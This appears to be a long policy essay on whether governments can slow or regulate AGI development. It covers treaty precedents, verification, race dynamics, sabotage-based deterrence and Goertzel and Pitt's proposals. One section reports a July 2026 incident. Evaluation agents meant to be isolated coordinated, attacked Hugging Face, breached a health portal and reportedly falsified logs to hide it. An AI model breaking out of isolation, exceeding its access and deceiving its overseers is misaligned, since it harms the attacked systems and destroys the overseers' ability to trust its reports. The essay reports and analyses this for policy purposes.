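The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they left underground tests out and finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. Both countries went on developing warheads through underground tests, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. A quick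 agreement on AI might likewise leave out whatever is hardest to check.

The Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nordic governments proposed controls in 1983, and in March 1985 governments agreed on a general convention that restricted nothing. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on the protocol then took only nine months. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had said it could develop substitutes in about five years. The first limits were also moderate, and governments could tighten them later.

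AI shares some of these advantages, since two countries matter most and a few firms make the chips. But nobody has a substitute for AGI. Inference-only chips might come closest, because they would let companies keep selling today's AI. The military value of AGI could also be enormous, and CNAS considers military value the most important obstacle.

Accidents have had mixed effects on how quickly governments reach agreements. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a nuclear test ban in 1954, a month after fallout from an American test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the treaty took nine and a half years. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments needed only six months to bring into force a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The negotiators could start from guidelines that the International Atomic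 Energy Agency had published a year earlier. Reporting an accident is also a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a weapon, and the convention didn't limit anybody's reactors.

### Whether the Sputnik moment has happened

The obvious candidate for a warning event in AI is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into its platform between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its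 agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

Calls for a slowdown followed within weeks. Amodei made one in September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to the General Assembly.

Much of the public already wanted this. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The institute favours regulation, but Gallup found something similar in 2025, when 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed as a result. Both polls predate the attack, so they can't show its effect. They suggest that people will support restrictions before AGI is plainly near, although people can say so in a poll without having to give anything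 up. Voters in both parties also showed in the November 2026 midterm elections that they opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Some of that opposition was about noise and pollution.

The attack alone doesn't quite fit Goertzel and Pitt's definition, which requires an achievement that makes AGI look both close and useful. Agents that hack a company during a test are mainly evidence of danger. In the second half of their dilemma, Goertzel and Pitt assume that the value of AGI will be easier to see than its risk, but a serious accident could make the risk easier to see. In 2026, however, evidence of value came at almost the same time as the attack, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

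President Trump seems to have had something like a Sputnik moment. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's name for AI). He has dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and wants to keep China from taking the lead. This is roughly how Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to react. It's less clear that other governments expect human-level AGI soon. Their statements in September were mostly about safety and human control, which they could want even if AGI were decades away.

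### What governments have done since July

Governments have talked a great deal since the attack, and American companies have made voluntary commitments. But by early December 2026, no country appeared to have accepted a binding international limit on AI development.

The UN General Assembly opened in the third week of September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common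 standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. A briefing places no obligations on states, though the council has the power to impose binding ones.

Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that American and Chinese officials were already talking privately and had just held their first AI dialogue. That week's summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They announced this about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick by diplomatic standards.

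Announcing a channel is easier than making it work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the current relationship allowed. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

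The governments had planned another exchange for November. Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and no separate session seems to have taken place by early December. On 20 November, two months after rejecting any international scheme, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ, he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

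Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition closely resembles the second half of Goertzel and Pitt's dilemma. But his change of position suggests that incidents can change even a reluctant government's mind. KJZZ notes that a series of US technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

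The most specific result from Shenzhen was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how this would work or be monitored. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The article adds that Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military operation, but neither it nor the 2024 agreement restricts AGI research.

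The White House accord is more concrete. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed it in late September, and officials met them again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They also promised a timetable for technical controls to stop models from entering other computer systems unexpectedly, a promise that addresses what happened in July. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that independent board committees will review compliance and that the companies will coordinate through their own industry group.

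The accord moved faster than any treaty in the table because it is voluntary and has only American signatories, so nobody had to negotiate with China or win a vote in Congress. For the same reasons, a company could abandon it without breaking the law, and it does nothing to reassure Beijing.

### Diplomacy and the forecasts

How much time governments have to reach an agreement depends mainly on when AI systems can do AI research without people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough, so these dates deserve some suspicion.

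In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Automated AI research could come well before AI meets that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

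If the fast forecasts are right, none of the treaties in the table would have come in time. Even at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, a proposal made in January 2027 would take effect four years after the end of 2028. Only something like the Chernobyl convention would be early enough, and it restricted very little. If the slow forecast is right, every successful treaty in the table except the Chemical Weapons Convention would arrive before AGI. Goertzel and Pitt's pessimism therefore depends on AGI arriving fairly soon, as well as on diplomacy being slow.

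A compute threshold could also go out of date during long negotiations. If efficiency kept tripling each year, matching Astra would require about 2 × 10^24 FLOP after 5.7 years, the time the Montreal Protocol took. After 9.5 years, the time the Partial Test Ban Treaty took, it would require about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could perform in under two months. A trend extended that far deserves little weight, but negotiators who fixed a threshold at the start of the talks would probably have to renegotiate it before the end.

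Governments could create the kind of bottleneck that Goertzel and Pitt thought the technology might run into by chance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that people most need time to keep AI under control, and that the United States and China could provide it. In *America First*, mtslive considers whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That would remove the need to wait for a treaty. But if China is one year behind, a complete halt would give diplomats about a year before the United States lost its lead, and every successful negotiation in the table took longer. A partial slowdown would last longer but reduce the danger less. Bessent has said publicly that the United States "must stay ahead", so for now the question is mostly theoretical.

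### Preparing a treaty in advance

Goertzel and Pitt assume that serious negotiations begin after the Sputnik moment. Governments or researchers could instead draft an agreement beforehand, for governments to sign when a warning makes it politically possible. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the US government "wakes up" to the danger and starts taking seriously ideas it had dismissed, such as a treaty with China. A government in that position would be much better off if it already had a draft agreement, trained inspectors and a register of chips. AI Frontiers argues that the means of verifying a slowdown are ready whenever politicians want one.

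There is some historical evidence that preparation helps governments agree quickly. Nuclear accident guidelines from 1985 helped them do so after Chernobyl. The test ban also benefited from a 1958 meeting in Geneva, where scientists from both sides studied how to detect tests. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it drew on a detailed report that American officials had published three months earlier. The Soviet Union understood the proposal and objected to its terms.

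July 2026 was a partial test of the idea. Scher and colleagues had published their draft treaty eight months earlier, so governments had a text to start from if they wanted to halt the most dangerous research. They chose an incident channel and further talks instead. A worse accident might produce a stronger response, but this one suggests that something other than a lack of drafts held governments back.

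Waiting for a worse accident is risky, because the first unmistakable warning could be an intelligence explosion already under way. An ambiguous warning is more likely, and governments could spend months arguing about what it meant. OpenAI took about a week to connect the July attack with its own agents, even though it had been running the evaluation. If a secret military project had a similar accident, the state running it might tell nobody.

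Governments could avoid some of this delay by signing early and making the limits conditional. The United States and China might agree now to stop training above a certain size if, for example, inspectors found that AI systems were doing most of a laboratory's research. Signing would demand little of either country while the condition looked remote, which helps with the first half of the dilemma. Both countries could also ratify the agreement in advance. In the US, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which could take too long to get in an emergency.

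Once the condition was met, each country would know much better what it was giving up, and the leading country could dispute that it had been met or withdraw. Inspections already in place would make this harder to do unnoticed. The two governments would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a warning, and they have not settled that even for the incident channel, where the only consequence is a message to the other side.

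## Whether regulation would slow a race or speed one up

An agreement that came too late would merely fail. Goertzel and Pitt also thought that a ban could do harm, and people who share their worry often run three claims together:

- A country that restricts its own research invites others to accelerate.
- A leaky ban moves the work to less careful countries, or underground.
- Fear of a rival's AGI could provoke an attack.

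Goertzel and Pitt made the claims about acceleration and leaks. James Miller raised the fear of an attack, in an argument that Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise. The claims apply to different situations.

| Claim | One country restricts itself | Treaty | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others accelerate | Applies | Applies to countries that stay out or cheat | Countries may race anyway |
| Work moves or hides | Applies, and moving abroad is legal | Applies if the treaty has gaps | Doesn't apply |
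| A losing country attacks | Possible, but less likely if the leader slows down | Possible if members suspect cheating | Applies |

The kind of attack Miller describes could happen without regulation, so the risk of one is a reason to oppose regulation only if regulation makes it more likely.

### Whether rivals would accelerate

Goertzel and Pitt thought the odds were "very high" that if one country slowed down, other nations would deliberately speed up to gain an economic advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the advantage could also be military.

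A rival can gain ground without speeding up. If the United States stopped AGI research and China kept its present pace, China would eventually pass it, which is reason enough for many American politicians to refuse. The claim that China would also speed up needs a further reason. A government with little hope of winning might spend more once it saw an opening, and researchers and investors who could no longer work in America might go elsewhere.

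There are also reasons to expect regulation to slow a race. Countries race partly because they fear losing, and in the 2013 race model a team takes more care when its rival does. A halt by the leader could also slow its followers. If DeepSeek copied Western models, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, an American halt would leave Chinese developers with nothing newer to copy.

Biological weapons provide a discouraging precedent. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union expanded its own secret programme, reportedly in part because some officials assumed that the Americans were continuing theirs. The case resembles a limit on AGI research fairly closely, since the United States gave up offensive research as well as the weapons. But the 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could neither confirm American restraint nor expect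 anyone to catch its own violations.

Light rules may provoke little reaction from rivals because they give them little advantage to exploit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. But those rules are much milder than a cap on training, which would have to slow developers to succeed.

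### Where the work would go

Goertzel and Pitt concede that a widely violated ban would slow AGI development somewhat. But they object that it would also shift the work from cooperating developed countries to "rogue nations", making it less likely that the first AGI's makers would care about ethics.

A ban that only careful developers obey can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a careful developer's AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a careless developer's has a 50 per cent chance, and careful developers would finish first nine times out of ten without a ban. The overall risk without a ban is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 per cent. If only careless developers try to build AGI under a ban, the ban reduces the risk only if it stops them more than 54 per cent of the time. If it stops them half the time, the risk is 25 per cent, slightly higher than without a ban.

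The result depends heavily on how careful the law-abiding developers are. If their AGI would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the risk without a ban is 41 per cent, and a ban has to work only 18 per cent of the time to reduce the risk. Somebody who thinks today's leading companies are reckless therefore has less reason to worry about displacement than somebody who trusts them. The example also leaves out any benefit from delay, which might allow safety research to catch up.

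A frontier AI project now needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, whereas in 2012 it was easy to imagine a rogue nation building AGI with a few good programmers. A treaty that included the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could therefore deny outsiders most of the chips they needed. This makes the objection that research would move elsewhere fairly weak at first, but it would become stronger as algorithms improved and smaller, hidden projects could do more.

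### Evidence from chip controls and other restrictions

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had made to comply with the first rules. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China a year after introducing those rules.

The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive even with far less computing power. In their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Vaynman and Volpe judge that chip export controls appear insufficient to change the overall trend towards rough parity between the United States and China, and cite DeepSeek as an example. The controls may still have had an effect, since China might have drawn level or gone ahead with more chips. It is also hard to say how much of the inventiveness came from the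 shortage, because DeepSeek had good reasons to save money anyway.

Export controls are a poor test of whether a country that limits its own research makes its rivals accelerate, because they restrict the rival and leave the country imposing them free to continue at full speed. They are better evidence of how researchers respond to a shortage of computing power. A compute cap would create the same shortage, giving researchers the same reason to get more out of fewer chips. Even if everybody obeyed the cap, some effort would probably move from larger training runs to more efficient algorithms, and the threshold would go out of date sooner. The MIRI draft's limits on research are partly an attempt to prevent this.

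China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is a closer match for a national ban on large training runs, because it restricted what owners could do with computers they already had. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from nearly half that spring to zero in July, but was back above a fifth by September, apparently because some miners had gone underground. The American share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 38 per cent the following January. Mining moved abroad and into hiding within months, much as Goertzel and Pitt would have predicted.

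Mining is unusually easy to move, however. A miner needs cheap electricity and an internet connection, while a frontier laboratory also needs hundreds of specialists and fast links between thousands of chips. Miners could also move to the United States and Kazakhstan. If those countries had banned mining at the same time, far fewer machines would have been relocated, so the case is better evidence about unilateral rules than about treaties.

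AI companies' reactions to European law have been milder. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases were about where to offer products. A company can withhold a product from Europe and still employ researchers in Paris, so neither case shows what a ban on research would do.

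Scientists sometimes move because of limits on research. The biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England, in 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund work on human embryonic stem cells. One well-known departure doesn't show how many other scientists would leave. Also, the American dispute was about public money, which matters less to AI researchers at some of the world's richest companies.

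### The fear of a first strike

Whether a country losing the race would launch a nuclear strike, as Miller suggests it might, depends on how badly its leaders want to be first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues similarly that the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters leaders who think losing their sovereignty would be worse than a nuclear war.

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, rejects the premise that losing the race means losing sovereignty. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or defend itself perfectly against them. The attacker could not test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys and move its launchers. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, the losing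 side in Miller's scenario would be destroying itself to avoid a loss of sovereignty that it could have prevented by keeping its submarines at sea.

Its leaders might not see it that way. In the same collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers believe it can do. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and the result was a disaster for Japan. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but Trump did so when he remarked that "whoever wins SI wins."

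Mueller also points out that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies pay for the breakthrough, steal or copy the results, and concentrate on using them better. Bombing the laboratories would then be self-defeating. History is mildly reassuring too. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it.

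An attack could be conventional and aimed at something other than a laboratory. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was one moderator's judgement in a game, but the mechanism is plausible because a country that can't buy the chips has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

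Regulation could raise or lower the risk of an attack. A treaty that both sides trusted would remove the main motive, but a suspected violation could become a new reason to strike. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals have. If so, a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one. This is an argument against a pause, which would prolong that period, though inspections would answer much of it by showing each side what the other was doing. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

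### When cheating pays

Miller thought that every country would want to avoid such a war, but that most would still break a treaty because it would be so easy to run a secret programme. Whether a country would break a treaty depends on how much it stands to gain and how likely it is to get away with it.

The following example is original, and its numbers are invented. Let T be the value to a country of cheating undetected, R the value of restraint on both sides, and P the value of a race between them. Suppose that with probability d inspectors catch the cheat in time, and both sides then race. Cheating is worth (1 − d)T + dP on average, while restraint is worth R. Restraint therefore pays when

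d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, d must be at least 4/8, or 0.5, so inspectors would have to catch at least half of all violations in time.

Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that leaves every country with a payoff of zero. If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent when one country cheats alone and 50 per cent when both race, T falls to 7 and P to 1. The required d is then 1/6, or about 0.17. If the danger were great enough to push T below 6, a country would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Persuading leaders that accidents are likely could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would. But a government that dismisses the danger will behave as though T were still 10, whatever the actual risk.

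The example leaves out a good deal. Each row below changes one thing in the version without accidents.

| Change | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Sanctions cost a detected cheat a further 2 points | 40% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country 10% of the time, and both sides then race | 55% |
| The rival has a one-in-three chance of cheating successfully, which leaves an honest country with nothing | 63% |
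| A detected cheat keeps a head start worth 2 points | 67% |

Distrust has an especially strong effect. If a country thinks its rival has a two-in-three chance of cheating successfully, its own restraint is worthwhile only if the detection rate is 100 per cent. If it thinks the chance is any higher, it should cheat whatever the inspectors do. The example also leaves out differences between the two countries, their reputations, their domestic politics and all other actors. A country that is far behind may value mutual restraint much more than the leader does.

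The condition is also harder to meet than it looks because inspectors must detect a forbidden run in time. Suppose they visit a site at random, once every 90 days on average, and always recognise a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the inspectors have about a 28 per cent chance of arriving before the run ends. With visits every 30 days, the chance is 62 per cent. Quarterly visits would be enough in the version with accidents, but the version without accidents would need monthly visits. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors work on site alongside laboratory staff, which would raise the chance further, but neither approach would detect runs at sites the inspectors don't know about.

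### Punishing a violator

Sanctions discourage cheating only if they can still hurt the violator when they begin. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand them. Three months of argument at the Security Council would do much more harm if AI had made research 20 times as fast than if it had only doubled the pace.

Sanctions can fail even without an intelligence explosion. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons. The United States and China would be much harder to punish than North Korea, which is one of the poorest countries in the world. Countries that imposed sanctions on either of them would badly damage their own economies, so a violator might not expect them to follow through.

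Force has a similar limit. A coalition might seize or destroy a secret data centre in a small country, but Fearon's point about nuclear weapons also applies to large violators, since nobody can safely invade the United States or China to enforce a treaty. If punishment afterwards is too slow and invasion is too dangerous, the remaining option is to stop the project before it succeeds.

### Deterrence by sabotage

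*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on that option. The system's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modeled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

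*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, assumes that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project and, if it seemed close to success, disable it. It could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Each state knows that its rivals can do this, so it has less reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't urging anyone to attack. They think states would behave like this anyway, and want to make the behaviour more predictable.

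Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would work today because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They recommend that states agree on a ladder of responses, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, let each other verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

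Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before a rival's project is finished. A state using MAIM therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and it can act without the victim knowing who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison only partly supports their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

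#### Whether the threat would deter

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay to answer several critics. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and other RAND colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well keep going. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, makes a similar point.

Suppose again that a state values restraint at 6 and success at 10, and that sabotage leaves it k points worse off than restraint would have. If k is 0, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If k is 1, rivals must be able to stop the project 80 per cent of the time to deter it, and if k is 4, half the time. Sabotage that merely cancels a project is therefore a weak deterrent unless it almost always works. A failed attempt must also leave the state worse off in some other way, such as through wasted billions or a dangerous confrontation.

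Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a determined state from trying. They argue that rivals would raise the pressure step by step, the state would have to divert resources from research to defence, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, and a policy that slows and exposes a bid for superintelligence is worth having, but it falls well short of the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name.

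A country that is behind may also welcome an exchange of sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr compare such a country to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If America's AI industry were worth far more than China's, threatening to wreck China's in return for an attack on America's wouldn't deter China much.

#### Mistakes, timing and escalation

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worries that sudden advances could surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that states would spy and plan attacks anyway, but if governments come to regard sabotage as a normal response, some will probably use it on weaker evidence than they would otherwise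 demand.

Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger. An earlier trigger would give states more time but would also cover more harmless work. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, and a leading company might cross a line drawn at "mostly automated" research weeks before anybody noticed.

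Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for total power. Mueller notes that the law may permit a strike against an imminent attack but usually forbids one against a danger that is merely expected. A state would therefore have trouble legally justifying a strike on a half-built data centre.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to MAIM, observing that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. MAIM might therefore achieve through coercion the restraint that a treaty aims for. But the paper also identifies what may be MAIM's worst weakness. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

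To prevent this, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against heavy protection, and they want inspections to replace spying and sabotage before it happens. Yet companies have ordinary reasons to protect their models from thieves, and the same security keeps saboteurs out. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily keep its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, since the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. If governments can't rely on sabotage for long, they will need inspections fairly soon, and will have to negotiate them with the rival whose data centres they have been preparing to attack.

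## Guiding or pacing development instead of stopping it

Most people who oppose a ban on AGI research still want to influence how developers build AGI, or how fast, and think this is easier than stopping development.

### Goertzel and Pitt's programme

Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee a friendly AGI, so they make nine recommendations for improving the odds. Several concern the system itself, such as giving it stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages, much as people teach children. Others concern how people develop it, including working in the open, developing a theory of AGI ethics at the same time, keeping people closely involved when an AGI starts to improve itself, and starting soon.

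They prefer openness partly because they distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders can find mistakes in published code. Secrecy also offers less protection than it seems to, because a member can defect or somebody can seize the project by force. They admit that terrorists could copy an open project. But they say terrorist groups make little use of dangerous knowledge already public, because their members rarely have the skills to turn it into working technology. They don't think anyone can weigh these considerations rigorously.

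The point about terrorists is weaker now because a capable model can supply some of the skill they lack. Openness now often means publishing a model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, while the leading American models are mostly closed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anyone can run and modify an open-weight model, but its weights are billions of numbers that reviewers can't read the way a programmer reads code. Publishing them therefore allows most of the misuse Goertzel and Pitt feared but only part of the outside review they hoped for.

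In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt argued for starting AGI development soon, while hardware was limited. The same AGI design takes longer to develop on slow computers with poor tools than on fast ones, so they expected an early start to make progress gradual and let people revise their ideas about ethics at each stage. If careful developers waited, somebody who cared little about ethics might later build AGI in a hurry by brute force. Goertzel and Pitt saw no danger at the time of practical work getting ahead of ethical theory.

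That period of scarce hardware is over. Ten H100 chips now perform as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, although the H100's figure is for less precise arithmetic. A developer could reply that today's hardware is still scarce compared with 2036's, but somebody could say the same in any year, so the argument would always favour hurrying. The argument also depends on hardware progressing independently of AI, but AI companies now pay for much of the world's production of advanced chips, so developing AI sooner makes fast hardware arrive sooner too.

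The argument still works against a badly designed pause. If governments stopped large training runs for five years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled annually, the first developer to resume could use 32 times as much computing power as before, and progress would come in a jump. Governments could avoid this by also limiting the production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would.

Goertzel and Pitt's advice on self-improvement looks better today. They advise that an AGI stay in constant contact with people and other AGIs while it modifies itself, which would slow it down but make a sudden change for the worse less likely. They note that this is almost the opposite of sealing the AGI off from the world. But the AGI would need a strong built-in wish to consult others, and a developer in a race saves time by leaving the consultation out. They offer no way to make competitors follow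 their advice, so it faces the same collective-action problem as a treaty.

Goertzel and Pitt's ideal was progress slow enough for people to rethink their designs at each stage. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities are now improving too fast for safety work to keep up. If he is right, Goertzel and Pitt's ideal is now a reason to slow down.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel and Pitt observe that an all-powerful world government could make AGI and its ethics advance together, but that history shows the drawbacks of such power. They suggest giving similar power to a machine, which they call an "AGI Nanny" (Goertzel elsewhere calls it an "AI Nanny"). It would be at least as intelligent as a person and able to watch and police the world, but would not want to reproduce or radically improve itself. It would leave most science alone and forcibly prevent work that seemed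 to be leading too early to highly advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radical enhancement of the human brain. Once people understood AGI well enough, it would give up control.

They think this could work in principle but raise serious doubts. They don't know how the Nanny could come to power ethically, or what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. Building it might also be no easier than building an AGI that improves itself without limit. Both projects might use much the same technology, so the Nanny's builders could end up racing a more reckless team that had a copy of their code.

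The plan has nearly all the difficulties of a treaty. Somebody would have to define "premature" research precisely enough for a machine to act on it. The Nanny would have to look for that research everywhere, which would require much more surveillance than inspecting data centres. China would be very unlikely to accept an American Nanny, and a government that thought its rival had almost finished one would have a strong motive to sabotage it.

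The Nanny would be harder to trust than the AI inspectors that Shulman imagined. Those inspectors would only report violations, so people could examine an accusation before acting on it, whereas the Nanny would act on its own judgement and might be impossible to overrule. Its builders would need to be sure that it would not try to improve itself and would give up power. Anyone who could confirm this about a system as intelligent as a person would already have solved much of the problem that the Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve.

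### Paying for safety

McGinnis argued in 2010 that the US government should fund research into safe AGI and not restrict other work. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. This avoids most of the obstacles to regulation, since the government would not have to inspect foreign laboratories or persuade foreign governments. If a panel misjudged a project, it would waste a grant, but it would not ban useful research as a regulator might.

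Public funding for research could reduce the danger even in a race. The 2013 race model assumes that a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Suppose publicly funded research reduces this to k units of speed. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, then gains only kε in speed. Its expected gain falls to kεse/μ, its expected loss is still ε/n, and the equilibrium level of safety becomes s = μ/(kne). With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent, and reducing it to 0.2 removes the risk. Every team has to receive the results, though, so the government would have to share them with foreign rivals too.

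It's unclear whether grants could achieve this much. A grant programme might have shaped the small field of 2010, but it would have little influence on companies that now spend billions. It would also give the government no power over a company that ignores the research. McGinnis's panels would fund advances in AI as well as safeguards, which could speed up the race.

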